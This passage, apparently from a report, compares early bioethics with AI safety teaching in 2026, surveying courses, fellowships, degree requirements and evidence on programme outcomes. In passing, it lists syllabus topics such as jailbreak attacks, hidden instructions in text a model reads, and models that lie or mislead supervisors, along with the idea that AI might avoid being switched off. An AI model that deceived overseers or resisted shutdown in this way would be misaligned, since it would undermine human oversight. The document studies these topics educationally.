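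These people are not typical of those who give ethics advice in American hospitals. A survey about jobs and pay probably attracts people who do the work as a career. The national surveys of hospitals found that very few consultants had advanced training in bioethics and that most ethics programmes paid for no staff time. The requirement that hospitals handle ethical issues created far more part-time ethicists than professional ones, so the consultant in a small hospital is more likely to be a nurse, doctor or chaplain who took on ethics alongside another job.

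### Who bioethicists are now

For *Bioethicists Today* (2024), Leah Pierson and colleagues surveyed American bioethicists about their backgrounds and views. According to their online summary, *Survey*, they tried to contact everyone who had presented at the ASBH's annual conference in 2021 or 2022 or was affiliated with an American bioethics training programme. Of the 1,713 people contacted, 824 (48%) completed the survey. The results therefore describe academic bioethics better than they describe hospital committees.

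The journalist Stacey Kusterbeck reports that 81% of respondents were white and 61% had a parent with a degree beyond college. About 87% called themselves liberal to some degree, 9% moderate and 4.5% conservative. Fewer than half belonged to an organised religion, although theologians helped to found the field. Bioethics was less diverse than American academia as a whole. Toby Schonfeld, then president of the ASBH, wrote in *ASBH and the VIBeS Survey* (2024) that the findings mostly did not surprise her.

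Bioethicists differ from the public on several questions. Most (87%) thought abortion ethically permissible, a larger share than among Americans generally. Only 15% thought it permissible to pay people for organs such as kidneys, a practice the public supports more. Their views on helping patients end their lives were fairly close to those of the public and of physicians.

Pierson offers two explanations for the differences. Years of reading and argument may have changed bioethicists' minds, or the field may attract people who already held these views. A single survey can't distinguish between these explanations.

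American bioethicists are less religious than the public, so some of their disagreement with the public probably reflects who entered the field. *Comparing the results of two surveys on the views of bioethicists* (2024) reports Räsänen, Nissinen and Louhiala's survey of 200 scholars from bioethics journals, probably including some outside the United States. Among theists, 60.5% disagreed that abortion is permissible, compared with 10% of atheists. For voluntary euthanasia, the figures were 75% and 3.7%. Bioethicists' reluctance to allow payment for organs is harder to explain by religion and may have more to do with their training.

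The surveys suggest that replacing theologians with secular philosophers changed bioethicists' answers as well as their style of argument. In AI safety, both could similarly depend on whether teachers come mainly from computer science, philosophy, law or the AI companies.

### Did bioethicists narrow the questions?

Some of the field's strongest critics are sociologists and historians who think bioethicists gained authority by asking narrower questions. The historian David Rothman traces part of this to a 1969 case at Johns Hopkins Hospital, in which the parents of a baby with Down syndrome refused an operation to clear a blocked intestine, and the baby starved to death over 15 days. The outcry led the hospital to promise a review board for hard cases. Rothman notes that such a board considers who should decide for one infant, but not why most babies in intensive care come from poor families.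 Bosk also complained that bioethicists paid too little attention to the millions of Americans without health insurance.

Renée Fox and Swazey also wanted more attention to unequal access to health care and thought the field too American in outlook. Bosk thought the four principles were part of the problem because they made it harder to appreciate cultures that place less value on the individual.

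The sociologist John Evans makes a related charge about genetic engineering. In the 1950s and 1960s theologians and others asked whether scientists should alter human beings at all. Evans argues that scientists steered the debate towards government advisory committees, whose members discussed how to do it acceptably and no longer considered refusing to do it. The National Commission's mandate had the same limit, since Congress asked it for principles to govern research on human subjects, not for a judgement on which research was worth doing.

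Stevens argues that bioethicists turned political objections into matters for guidelines, and so helped the public accept technologies it had feared. Her best evidence comes from the Hastings Center's early years. In 1975 the National Institutes of Health refused to renew a grant for the Center's work on genetics, partly because reviewers saw an "antitechnological" bias and partly because the Center had not produced guidelines for screening agencies. The Center published guidelines on mass genetic screening but would not join a lawsuit by Black groups against compulsory sickle-cell tests for schoolchildren. Gaylin said in 1979 that he and his colleagues wanted to ensure that new issues reaching the public "won't be greeted with hysteria".

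Elliott criticises bioethicists' financial ties to industry. Early bioethicists mostly worked outside medical institutions, but the field became part of them as it gained legitimacy. Pharmaceutical and biotechnology companies began to pay bioethicists consulting fees and salaries, fund bioethics centres, and appoint bioethicists to advisory boards. A bioethicist who depends on a company for income has a reason not to question its main product.

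Albert Jonsen, a bioethicist and historian of the field, defends it by arguing that the national commissions radically changed how American scientists do research. The surgeons who fought Mondale's proposal support his case, since they plainly did not expect bioethicists to serve their interests. But Congress passed a weaker version of the proposal. The commission it created could study only research on human subjects, had no power to enforce its recommendations, and lasted four years.

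Cooperation also had advantages. If the Hastings Center had joined lawsuits and attacked scientists in the press, officials and doctors might have stopped listening to it, much as chemists turned against the early advocates of nanotechnology. An ethicist inside a company can also object to a trial before it begins, when outside critics may not yet know about it. Elliott's examples show that bioethicists took industry money, but not how often it changed their advice.

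Stevens's wider claim is also hard to test, because nobody knows whether Americans would have rejected these technologies without bioethicists. The public grew used to many inventions that no ethicist examined. Some bioethicists also tried to stop research. President George W. Bush's bioethics council, under its conservative chair Leon Kass, recommended a four-year moratorium on federal funding for research cloning.

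AI safety would enter universities with existing ties to industry, since many of its best-known researchers work for the companies that build the most capable models. The early Hastings Center could refuse corporate money because foundations and the government funded it, and university AI safety programmes would need similar backing to do the same.

### Losing authority

Kass's appointment in 2001 split the field, and bioethicists on each side allied with political movements. Evans argues that many religious conservatives and libertarians no longer believe bioethicists speak for the public's values. First Things' *The Failure of Bioethics*, an essay in a religious journal, holds that the gap has since widened. Humanize's *bioethics is becoming just another social justice political movement* (2025), a partisan commentary, objects to a survey in which about 75% of respondents said a key aim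 of bioethics should be to advance social justice. Renée Fox and Swazey had criticised the field for doing too little to advance it.

The political split also showed how much federal bioethicists' authority depended on other people's cooperation. When Bush restricted funding for research on embryonic stem cells, scientists took their case to the states. In 2004 California's voters approved $3 billion for the research without needing a federal commission's endorsement. Wightman, a physician and bioethicist, thinks that activists and political groups have since replaced bioethicists in much of health policy. *Policymakers' engagement with ethicists to improve public health in the United States* reports a survey of American officials that included a paragraph explaining what bioethicists do, in case some of the officials had never heard of them.

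## Which AI safety courses exist in 2026, and is anyone required to take them?

AI safety teaching in late 2026 consists of university electives, student reading groups, free courses run by outside organisations, and research fellowships. Nearly all of it is voluntary, and most of it is very new. For example, *About This Course* (2024) describes a graduate course on alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue the goals their makers intend, and says that most of the topics had not been taught in a similar course before.

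### University courses

The computer scientist Boaz Barak taught Harvard's first AI safety course in autumn 2025. The class, *CS 2881R* (2025), is a graduate course for people who already know the basics of machine learning. Barak (2025), in *AI Safety Course Intro Blog*, told Harvard and MIT students that they had to apply for a seat by submitting a "Homework Zero". For this, they had to reproduce emergent misalignment, in which a model trained on one narrow kind of bad output starts to behave badly in unrelated situations.

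Rinberg, the head teaching assistant, reports in *Reflections on TA-ing Harvard's first AI safety course* that 274 people filled in an interest form and 69 took the course. Harvard's official evaluation (2025) reports 65 students. Rinberg doubts that the course would have gone as well with undergraduates, because it played down grades and relied on students who wanted to learn. A required course can't count on having such students.

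Stanford's *CS120* (2025) requires less preparation. An optional lecture reviews the machine learning students need, and the final project can be an experiment, a literature review or a set of policy recommendations. Students also take a weekly quiz and review two classmates' projects.

*Mathematics for AI Safety* (2026) is a graduate course at the Fields Institute, a mathematics research centre in Toronto. It runs from September to December 2026 for up to 60 students, in person or online, and also has a University of Toronto course code. It is free for students from sponsoring universities and costs others 500 Canadian dollars. The only graded work is a research project, which should contribute something new to the field.

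The Fields Institute refers its students to lecture notes from three similar courses: Barak's, Roger Grosse's at Toronto and Lionel Levine's at Cornell. In *Math (education) for AI safety*, Levine says one reason to teach mathematicians the subject is that "many of today's math majors will be tomorrow's AI engineers." Cornell also has voluntary research groups of three to six people, some of which work on the mathematics of AI safety (Cornell, 2026).

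The University of Tübingen in Germany taught *AI Safety* to master's students from April to July 2026. Oxford taught *AI Safety and Alignment* over five days in October 2025. Any Oxford student could attend the lectures, but the organisers reserved the afternoon laboratory sessions for one doctoral programme, whose students may have been expected to attend.

Other American courses differ mainly in format. In Princeton's *COS 598A*, panels of students debate a research paper each week, with two critics and two defenders. UC San Diego's *DSC 291 Safety in Generative AI* (2025) used model-training tools donated by the AI company Thinking Machines. UC Santa Barbara's *AI Alignment* (2026) is one of the few courses for undergraduates.

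Few of these courses look secure. Barak's Harvard course is officially called *Topics in Foundations of ML: AI Alignment and Safety*, and departments usually use a "topics" course for material that changes with the instructor. Rinberg thinks the course depended on a good professor and on staff willing to give it a great deal of time. The University of Tübingen has an AI safety module with rotating lecturers, which should help it survive when one of them leaves, but the catalogue lists its frequency as irregular and gives no date for the next one.

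### Thirteen weeks at Harvard

Harvard's published schedule for autumn 2025 shows what a broad AI safety course covers.

| Week | Topic | What it involves |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Introduction | Testing whether good behaviour that a model learns in one setting spreads to others |
| 2 | How developers train language models | Learning from human ratings, from written principles and by trial and error |
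| 3 | Attacks | Prompts that get a model to break its rules, instructions hidden in text it reads, and theft of the model itself |
| 4 | Model specifications | Documents that set out how a model should behave, and tests of whether it complies |
| 5 | Content policies | What companies let their models produce, and how they enforce the limits |
| 6 | Recursive self-improvement | Whether AI could speed up AI research, and how fast progress might then become |
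| 7 | Capabilities and safety | How making models more able relates to making them safer |
| 8 | Scheming and deception | Models that cheat on their objectives or mislead the people supervising them |
| 9 | Economic effects | Jobs, productivity and inequality |
| 10 | Interpretability | Working out what happens inside a model when it produces an answer |
| 11 | Emotional reliance and persuasion | Listed together with regulation, standards and audits |
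| 12 | Military and surveillance uses | Autonomous weapons, the risk of escalation and mass surveillance |
| 13 | Possible futures | Students present their projects |

Most weeks had a scheduled experiment, which a group of students could volunteer to run and present. The one planned for week eight was to give a model an impossible task or conflicting goals and see whether it lied. Every student also had to reproduce a published safety result in the middle of the term and write a research paper at the end. Groups could claim back about $50 for the reproduction and about $500 for the paper, but most students used much less.

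The schedule named ten guest lecturers, eight of whom worked at OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind. The other two came from Redwood Research and Apollo Research, which study AI safety and do not build frontier models. Barak is also on OpenAI's technical staff, which the course page discloses as a potential conflict of interest. He wrote there that he would be glad to see graduates work on safety anywhere, including at OpenAI's competitors. Stanford relied less on companies, which supplied three of its seven guests.

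One reader of Rinberg's account worried that courses close to OpenAI would dismiss the gravest dangers, such as the company's interest in AI that can improve itself. Another replied that an instructor only needs to make clear that working for an AI company is controversial, and that people who are very worried about AI rarely get the chance to teach in computer science departments. Barak scheduled a whole week on self-improvement, but a class can cover how fast AI might improve itself without asking whether companies should pursue this.

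### Reading groups, open courses and fellowships

Much AI safety teaching takes place outside degree programmes. At MIT, students in the group MIT AI Alignment run *AI Safety Fundamentals* (2026), an eight-week reading group that meets weekly in small sections and sets no work between meetings. It covers neural networks, how training can go wrong, bioterrorism, cyberwarfare, American export controls and careers in the field. Students at Brown have a similar programme on policy. The Brown AI Safety Team's *BAIST Policy Program Syllabus* (2025) states that the goal is to prepare people to start a career in AI safety.

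BlueDot Impact, a philanthropic organisation that teaches mostly online, has far more students than any university course. It has trained more than 10,000 people across its courses since 2022 and raised $71 million. Its *Technical AI Safety* course is free and takes 30 hours, spread over six days or six weeks. Participants read and write on their own, then meet on Zoom in groups of about eight with an expert. BlueDot also introduces promising participants to employers and gives some of them small grants.

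The French Center for AI Safety (CeSIA) publishes an open textbook, the *AI Safety Atlas*. CeSIA's *AI Safety Courses* lists groups that have used it in Hungary, India, Brazil, Norway and elsewhere, as well as a master's course at two of France's écoles normales supérieures, which are elite teaching and research schools. One round of AI Safety Collab, an eight-week programme that local groups run together, had 236 participants from over 30 countries. Participants can usually earn a certificate by attending 80% of the sessions, reading the textbook and completing a project.

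Fellowships are the most selective stage. ARENA trains people in the engineering skills that safety research needs, and MATS pairs fellows with established researchers or other mentors. BlueDot presents its course as preparation for these and six similar programmes. Not all fellowship places are for researchers. In MATS's *Coefficient Giving — Technical AI Safety* stream, fellows learn to assess grant applications and help start new organisations.

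| Programme | Length | Who takes it | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harvard | 13 weekly classes | 65 to 69 students | Elective, by application |
| Stanford | One quarter | Enrolled students, plus auditors if there is room | Elective |
| Fields Institute | 12 weeks | Up to 60 students, plus auditors if there is room | Elective |
| Tübingen | One semester, 180 hours of work | Master's students | Optional, offered irregularly |
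| Oxford | Five days | Any student for lectures, one doctoral programme for laboratory sessions | Optional for most |
| MIT AI Alignment | Eight weekly meetings | Small student groups | Voluntary |
| AI Safety Collab | Eight weeks, plus an optional four-week project | 236 people in one round | Voluntary, with a certificate |
| BlueDot | 30 hours | Groups of about eight | Voluntary, by application |
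| MATS and ARENA | Several weeks or months | People preparing for a career in the field | Competitive |

Philanthropists pay for much of this. Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, is the funder that commissioned Muehlhauser's study of bioethics. Its technical AI safety team made more than $150 million in grants in 2025, for research as well as training. Its *Course Development Grants* paid academics in any country to create university courses on subjects it thought important. One of its grant-makers also offered, in a comment on Rinberg's post, to help other universities with the administrative costs of running the Harvard seminar.

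This is a lot of money compared with what early bioethics had, which was perhaps $10–20 million from the late 1960s through the 1970s. Even if prices have risen sevenfold since then, that is $70–140 million today, and BlueDot alone has raised about as much as the lower figure. AI safety is therefore less likely than bioethics was to stall for lack of founding grants.

Most of the money, however, goes to programmes that recruit people to work on AI safety. BlueDot calls itself a talent pipeline, and both student groups include careers in safety in their purpose. Such programmes could greatly increase the number of safety specialists while barely reaching ordinary engineers, who are unlikely to apply. Medical schools, by contrast, required future surgeons and radiologists to study ethics, though most had no wish to become ethicists.

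### Is a common core forming?

The technical courses cover much of the same material. Harvard, Stanford, the Fields Institute, Tübingen, MIT's student group and BlueDot all teach alignment and interpretability. All except Harvard list scalable oversight, the question of how people can supervise AI systems that outperform them at a task. The four university courses also cover jailbreaks, prompts that get a model to ignore its rules.

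The courses differ more in what they teach beyond these methods. The Fields Institute course covers game theory between AI agents, formal proofs that a system is safe, and mathematical models of why an AI might seek power, but it has no week on law or policy. Stanford's course covers fairness and includes a session on AI and mental health. Its course page says that white men in rich countries have written much of the literature on existential risk, and that the instructors looked for readings by a broader range of scholars.

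Philosophers teach another version of AI safety. The reading list for a general-education course at the University of Hong Kong (HKU) includes work on moral uncertainty, a well-known investigation of racial bias in software, experiments on deceptive models, and academic arguments about whether AI could cause a catastrophe.

"Safety" can mean different things within one university. Stanford's *MS&E338 Aligning Superintelligence* covers why an AI far more capable than people might act against its operators' intentions, and whether the result could be catastrophic. The Stanford Center for AI Safety also lists courses on robot navigation and feedback control, where safety mostly means that a machine does not crash. A department told to require "AI safety" could therefore comply with either kind of course.

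No standard textbook has emerged, although several people have tried to provide one. The Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, released a full set of lectures and assignments before most of these university courses existed. *Announcing the Introduction to ML Safety course* expressed the hope that the course would become the default for machine learning researchers. Dan Hendrycks, who designed it, later wrote a textbook, which the Fields Institute now lists only as suggested reading. *CS 690S* (2026), at the University of Massachusetts, has no textbook. Most courses assign recent research papers.

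One reason is that the material dates quickly. Ngo's *AGI Safety Fundamentals alignment curriculum*, one of the earliest widely used reading lists, now carries a notice that this version is obsolete. A chapter on jailbreaks may be out of date within a year, while a textbook on informed consent can last for decades.

Even so, the two strongest candidates, Hendrycks's book and CeSIA's *Atlas*, come from organisations founded to reduce the risks of AI. Medical schools were in a similar position when they began to require ethics and had only the bioethicists' textbook. Instructors who had to teach AI safety at short notice would probably use whatever complete set of materials was free and ready, and adopt its authors' view of which risks matter most.

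### What degrees require

The best evidence on American degrees is *Mapping AI Programs in the U.S.*, which collected published requirements in April 2026 from 569 institutions that produce 86% of the country's computer science graduates. It was able to analyse 66 AI majors and 87 AI minors. Of the majors, 92% required a course in AI or in AI and machine learning combined, and 77% required a machine learning course.

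An ethics course was compulsory in 25 of the majors (37.9%) and 21 of the minors (24.1%). The study had categories for robotics, computer vision, responsible or ethical AI, and several other subjects, but none for AI safety. A required safety course could have been counted under ethics or "miscellaneous AI", but if more than a handful of majors had required one, it would probably have had its own category.

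The 37.9% is almost the same as the share of medical schools that required a separate ethics course in 2000 (37%), but the similarity is misleading because every American doctor went through one of those medical schools or a similar one, while most AI developers did not major in AI. The paper cites a count of 104 bachelor's graduates in AI in 2023, from 19 universities. That number is growing quickly, and the researchers' count of AI majors rose from 62 to 73 between January and April 2026. Even so, requirements in these degrees will reach only a small part of the workforce for years.

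About every ten years, a task force led by the Association for Computing Machinery recommends what ordinary computer science degrees should contain. Its 2023 guidelines give AI 12 of the 270 core hours, up from none in the previous edition. One of the five core AI units is on applications and social impact, and none is on safety. The guidelines are only advice, and *Mapping AI Programs* found no university that documented applying them to its whole curriculum.

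*Developing Strategies to Increase Capacity in AI Education* (Cowit, Tadimalla and colleagues, 2025) reports on a series of discussions among educators, organized by the Computing Research Association. The educators recommended considerably different coursework for an AI major than for AI teaching within computer science, including in how broadly and deeply it covered ethics. Some wanted rigorous mathematics courses early in the degree, while others feared that these would put promising students off.

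Health AI is a useful test case because its students work on systems that can injure patients. Giancotti, Santucci and colleagues (2026), in *Data Provenance and Ethics in the Curricula of U.S. Health AI Education*, examined 36 American programmes, from short courses to master's degrees, by reading the programmes' published descriptions of themselves. Ethics appeared in 29 of them (80.6%), but only 8 (22.2%) taught data provenance, meaning how health data are produced, whom they leave out, and what a model trained on them therefore can't learn.

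Data provenance is close to what an AI safety course would teach a hospital's developers. Giancotti and colleagues describe a sepsis prediction model that hundreds of American hospitals were using before independent researchers found that it missed two-thirds of cases. They argue that failures like this often begin in the data. Yet 22 of the 29 programmes that taught ethics did not teach provenance, and none of the seven master's degrees did.

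The 80.6% figure is also generous. The survey counted any public mention of ethics, bias, privacy or regulation, and recorded whether a programme covered the subject, not whether every student had to study it. The same loose counting made 84% of medical schools in the mid-1980s appear to have a compulsory ethics course. If a future survey reports that most computing degrees "include AI safety", readers should check whether that means a term's teaching or a mention on a web page.

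Health AI instructors also differ in background from the philosophers and theologians who brought ethics into medical schools. The 36 programmes named 92 instructors, of whom 76.1% came from computing, informatics or statistics and only three from the social sciences or humanities.

Some universities now require students to study AI. *IU, Purdue add AI requirements to curriculum ahead of new school year* (Vesperini, 2026) reports that Indiana University Bloomington and Purdue University are requiring AI courses to prepare students for work. At Indiana's business school, an introduction to generative AI and a follow-up course are becoming a permanent part of the curriculum. *Cornell Launches AI Critical Literacy Program for All First-Year Undergraduate Students* (Cornell Daily Sun, 2026) describes a programme that began after a trial in the spring. These changes show that a university can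 introduce compulsory AI teaching within a year or so. The teaching is mostly about using AI well, and only a small share of the students taking it will go on to build AI.

### Which stage of medical ethics this resembles

Judging by the medical school surveys, AI safety teaching in 2026 most resembles medical ethics teaching in 1972, when some schools offered an ethics elective or touched on ethics in other subjects, but none required a course. By 1974 six medical schools required some ethics teaching. AI safety appears to have nothing comparable, except possibly Oxford's week of teaching for one doctoral programme.

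AI safety is probably less widely taught now than medical ethics was in 1972, when it was already present in some form at 79 of the 94 schools. If a third of the 569 institutions in the American survey offered an AI safety elective, there would be about 190 such courses. Nobody has counted them, but the best-known ones are concentrated at a few research universities, and the Fields Institute listed three when it looked for similar courses to recommend.

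Outside universities, AI safety training is far ahead of where bioethics training was in the 1970s. The Hastings Center's summer workshops introduced many people to bioethics in that decade, but BlueDot has trained more than 10,000 people in AI safety in about four years. Medical schools struggled for decades to find people who could teach ethics. Universities may find more people who know AI safety, but AI companies will be trying to hire the same people at much higher salaries.

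## What do AI safety courses change in the people who take them?

Researchers have tested medical ethics courses with a few randomised trials and many studies that examined students before and after teaching. There is little evidence of that quality for AI safety courses. University instructors mostly ask students what they thought of the course, while the organisations behind open courses and fellowships count how many graduates later work in the field.

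### What students report

*Beyond Prompting* (Tan, Kamioka and Nguyen, 2026), presented at the large AI conference AAAI, describes a seven-week graduate elective at a science and engineering university in Japan. The 35 students who enrolled in 2024 did no programming. They learned how machine learning works and how generative models fail, then planned in teams how to test for one risk and reduce it.

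At the end of the course, the university sent the whole class an anonymous, voluntary questionnaire, and 19 students (54%) answered. Of these, 16 said they had at least somewhat achieved the goal of reasoning about ethics and safety, while two said they had not achieved it at all. The answers split the same way for machine learning fundamentals and the uses of AI, and 16 students were also satisfied with the course. The identical totals suggest that students may have been rating the course as a whole rather than what they had learned about each subject.

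Tan and colleagues consider the design effective for most students, but acknowledge that satisfied students may have been more likely to reply and that the survey can't show what caused any gains. They plan to test the next class before and after the course and to score its reports against a rubric. One team turned its project into a peer-reviewed workshop paper, which is better evidence of skill than a rating, although a strong team might have done that without the course.

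Harvard's students had even more reason to like their course, because they had competed for places. The head teaching assistant reported that 35 students, a little over half the class, answered the official questionnaire. Of 69 students, 21 answered a separate form, and the assistant published a ChatGPT summary of their replies with very little editing. Many students said they now had a clearer idea of what "safety" covers and could better separate speculative worries from concrete technical problems. Some became more interested in safety research, while others said the course confirmed an existing interest.

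Some students also said their broad position had not changed much, which is unsurprising in a class of volunteers. In a required course, students with no prior interest would have more room to change their minds but less reason to do the reading.

### Counting careers

In *2022 AI alignment course impact*, an unusually detailed account of its own results, BlueDot Impact reports on a course that received 450 applications, offered 342 places and cost about £440 per student. Staff estimated from application forms that 18 participants already worked on AI safety. They later searched participants' LinkedIn profiles and websites, surveyed them in January 2024, and found that 123 of the 342 (36%) were by then working on AI safety roughly full-time.

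The rise from 18 to 123 doesn't show how many people the course brought into the field, because people who sign up for an AI safety course already differ from people who don't (a selection effect). Suppose 1,000 people take a course and 100 of them later work in AI safety. The organiser can truthfully advertise that 10% of graduates entered the field. But if 80 of the 100 would have done so anyway, the course added only 20 people, or 2% of those who took it. The organiser can count the 100 but can only estimate the 80, by following similar people who did not take the course.

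BlueDot roughly estimated how many people entered AI safety because of its course. Of the 105 newcomers, 85 had already written in their applications that they wanted to work on AI safety. The other 20 had shown no such interest, and BlueDot believes that most of them would not be in the field without the course. On this estimate, the course was responsible for about a fifth of the newcomers, at a cost of about £7,500 each. Crediting it with all 105 would lower the cost to about £1,400 each.

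The true number could be higher or lower than 20. Some participants might have become interested in AI safety because of ChatGPT, which came out in November 2022, but some of the 85 might have dropped their plans without the course. BlueDot also had little record of who attended in 2022, so its figures include people who accepted a place and may have learned very little.

The MATS fellowship surveyed its alumni. *MATS Alumni Impact Analysis* (2024), posted under the forum name utilistrutil, reports that 72 alumni replied, a response rate of 46%, and that 78% of those who replied were working on alignment. The share among all the alumni surveyed would be about 36% if none of those who didn't reply were working on alignment, and about 90% if all of them were.

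The survey also asked alumni whether they would have published their research without MATS, and 78% of respondents said they "possibly" or "probably" would not have. This figure is hard to interpret because it combines the two answers, and "possibly" is a very weak claim. 30% of alumni said they would have joined without a stipend, and people that committed would probably have looked for another way into the field.

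### Who has tried to measure the difference?

In *Do AI safety talent programmes work?* (2026), Laura Thomas-Walters, an evaluation specialist who is new to AI safety, checked what 17 training programmes, including BlueDot, MATS and ARENA, had published about their results. None had published a comparison of its participants with rejected applicants or any other group. Two gave the response rate for the survey behind their claims, and one gave a full cost per outcome.

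The audit found that programmes tended to put their highest figures in their least detailed documents. LASR Labs, a research fellowship, said in recruitment posts, but nowhere else, that 90% of its alumni had gone on to work in AI safety or security. MATS and ARENA published fuller reports with lower figures and some discussion of limitations. ARENA takes only about 30 people at a time, so the careers of a few participants can change its results considerably.

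In *Where do AI Safety Fellows go?*, Chris Clay, an outsider, examined more than 600 profiles of current and former fellows from nine programmes and found that roughly 80% of alumni were still working in AI safety. Clay called the result preliminary. MATS gives a similar figure in a recruitment post, *Apply to MATS Summer 2026*.

| Programme | Published result | People counted | Who counted |
|---|---|---|---|
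| BlueDot, 2022 course | 36% work on AI safety roughly full-time | All 342 people offered a place | BlueDot |
| BlueDot, current courses | 25% find "impactful roles" within six months | No number given | BlueDot, on its website |
| MATS, 2024 report | 78% work on alignment | 72 alumni (46% response) | MATS |
| MATS, 2026 recruitment post | About 80% work in AI safety or security | 446 fellows to date, no method given | MATS |
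| LASR Labs | 90% went on to AI safety or security | No number given | LASR Labs |
| Talos Fellowship | 70% of alumni placed | 58 of 83 alumni | Talos, in a donation appeal |
| Nine fellowships | About 80% still work in AI safety | More than 600 profiles | Chris Clay |

None of these figures estimates what a programme added. BlueDot's use of application forms and MATS's questions to alumni come closest. AI Safety Camp, one of the least well-funded programmes, commissioned an outside assessment and published it in full. The assessors warned that the camp recruits people who are already interested in AI safety and may not have needed its help.

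Comparing accepted and rejected applicants would be a better method, and programmes already have most of the data. MATS, for example, received about 2,200 applications for summer 2026 and made about 120 offers. Thomas-Walters suggests comparing applicants who scored just above the cut-off with those who scored just below it, a method called regression discontinuity. With a cut-off of 70, applicants who score 69 are probably about as able and motivated as those who score 70. If many more of those who scored 70 than of those who scored 69 work in AI safety eighteen months later, the programme probably made the difference. Researchers could find most of the outcomes on LinkedIn. Most programmes are too small to do this alone and would have to pool their data.

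Ryan Kidd of MATS replied that the programme mainly aims to get people into safety careers faster, not to recruit people who would never have entered them. He added that the funder Coefficient Giving had done detailed internal studies of MATS's impact but had not published them. Others pointed out that a few outstanding fellows may account for most of a programme's value, and that a comparison near the cut-off would exclude them. Thomas-Walters answered that outstanding applicants are also the most likely to succeed without help. A comparison near the cut-off would show the effect of adding a few places, which would help a funder decide whether to expand a programme, but it would not measure the programme's total value.

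A training programme can help its graduates without enlarging the field. If employers in the invented example would have filled 15 of the 20 extra jobs with equally good applicants, the course would have changed 20 careers but added only five people's worth of work. A 2025 MATS survey gives some reason to take this possibility seriously, though its 123 respondents were probably the more engaged and successful alumni. When they explained how the programme had helped, 32 mentioned research or technical skill, 30 a stronger résumé, 24 professional connections and 21 a mentor's reference. Unlike skills, which make someone better at the job, a résumé or a reference may mainly help one good candidate beat another.

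### Who enters the field, and for which jobs?

AI safety fellowships take people with varied degrees but tend to favour applicants with closely related experience. Of the alumni in the 2024 MATS report, 40% had a bachelor's degree when they took part, 40% a master's and 20% a PhD.

For its main technical track in 2026, MATS based half of an applicant's score on research skills, 35% on engineering and mathematics, and 15% on soft skills. It then multiplied the research score by 0.6 if the applicant's experience was distant from the research on offer. An applicant from a distant field who scored 80 out of 100 for research would drop to 48, losing 16 points from the total. The rule makes sense for choosing people who can contribute within twelve weeks, but a field that recruits this way will tend to keep the disciplines it already has. The formula does not apply to MATS's policy, governance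 and theory tracks.

There is less evidence about countries. People can start learning about AI safety in many countries, through programmes such as AI Safety Collab, but the later stages seem concentrated in a few cities. BlueDot grew out of reading groups in Cambridge, and MATS fellows work in Berkeley, London or remotely.

Graduates go to AI companies, government bodies, non-profits and universities. BlueDot claims on a job board that hundreds of its graduates work at Anthropic, Google DeepMind and the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models. About 10% of MATS alumni have co-founded AI safety start-ups. Clay estimated that about 30 fellows, or 4.5%, worked at leading AI companies outside the safety teams.

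Even graduates of the most selective programmes do not always find a job quickly. *MATS Spring 2024 Extension Retrospective* reports on fellows who stayed for extra months of research. Within five months, 61% were working on AI safety full-time, a third were doing independent research, 22% were studying for a PhD and 17% had found no employment. Most had hoped to join a leading AI company, but MATS found no clear case of any of them succeeding. The percentages would fit a group of 18 people, so a single hire would have changed them noticeably. The companies have also grown a great deal since 2024.

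Some people in AI safety think the field trains too many researchers. The forum user guneyulasturker, who was planning a similar training effort for AI welfare, wrote that many people see too much focus on producing researchers as one of the mistakes in how AI safety grew. Thomas-Walters cites a review in which Weronika Żurek suggests that the field is short of senior mentors, experienced operations staff, grant-makers and people who build organisations. Żurek also estimates that research programmes will produce 2,000 to 2,500 fellows in 2026. BlueDot says only a few thousand people are working "to make AI go well", so one year's fellows could equal a large fraction of the existing workforce.

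If these estimates are about right, many fellows will not get a safety research job. They may go into ordinary engineering, where their training could spread safety habits, as supporters of required courses hope, or they may leave AI altogether. Both outcomes are failures in the career counts, although the first could improve the profession's norms more than adding another specialist would.

The complaint applies less to fellowships that prepare people for policy work, such as Talos and the Horizon Fellowship. The bigger gap may be in senior roles, which a twelve-week early-career programme can't fill.

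### Does knowing more change what people think or do?

Career counts don't show whether courses change the norms of people who build AI. Severin Field's 2025 survey of 111 AI experts is more relevant. In it, 78% agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, but only 21% had heard of "instrumental convergence", the idea that AI systems with very different goals might seek the same means to them, such as avoiding being switched off. The least worried experts also tended to know the fewest safety concepts.

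Field's result could mean that learning the concepts makes people worry, which would encourage anyone planning a course. It could equally mean that worried people read more about safety, which is the selection effect again. A one-time survey can't distinguish the two. To find out, researchers would have to teach the concepts to a random half of a group that had not asked to learn them.

For *Rethinking AI Literacy Education in Higher Education* (2026), Yu, Carroll and Bentley surveyed 139 people, nearly all of them students and most in computer science or data programmes at an American university. They first asked respondents to rate their concern about twelve named risks from 1 to 5. Then they described ten uses of AI without naming the dangers, and asked how risky each one was and how willing respondents would be to adopt it.

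Students were more concerned about the named risks, which averaged 3.70, than about the described uses, which averaged 2.98. Privacy and data security scored 3.98 as a named risk, but a smart-home assistant that learns its user's habits scored only 3.14. Yu and colleagues conclude that students who can name a risk often fail to recognise it in practice. But the gap may have a simpler explanation, since a student can reasonably worry a lot about privacy in general and think a smart-home assistant is one of the milder threats to it.

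Students in computing and data programmes were more concerned about the named risks than students from other subjects, but also more willing to adopt the systems. They did not rate the described uses as significantly riskier. Yu and colleagues suggest that technical knowledge makes students bolder by giving them a sense of control. However, the comparison group had only 23 students, whom the researchers recruited through other participants, and people who like AI are more likely to study it. The survey also did not measure safety teaching. Still, the result is a reason not to treat concern about AI risks as a sign that someone will refuse to build or use risky systems.

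Evidence on conduct comes mostly from individual cases. According to the 2024 MATS report, three alumni said they worked on AI capabilities, meaning developing more powerful systems. Two were at Anthropic, where their work included pretraining, the stage at which a model learns from vast amounts of text. The third was at an incubator for start-ups meant to help safety. The report does not show whether MATS made them more careful than their colleagues.

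In September 2026 Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic over the dangers of advanced AI. *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'* (Nolan, 2026) reports that important staff members who stayed publicly agreed that AI companies may be racing towards catastrophe. They knew the arguments about AI risk and found them convincing, so a difference in knowledge does not explain why Coxon left and they stayed. Coxon described a mood in which people were almost resigned to the race continuing and tried to make their own part of it as safe as possible.

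Courses that aim to change conduct by explaining risks have a problem when people already understand those risks. The staff who stayed at Anthropic may have believed that staying was the right choice, and a lecture on AI risk would not change that belief because they already knew the material well enough to teach it.

### Should graduates join the leading AI companies?

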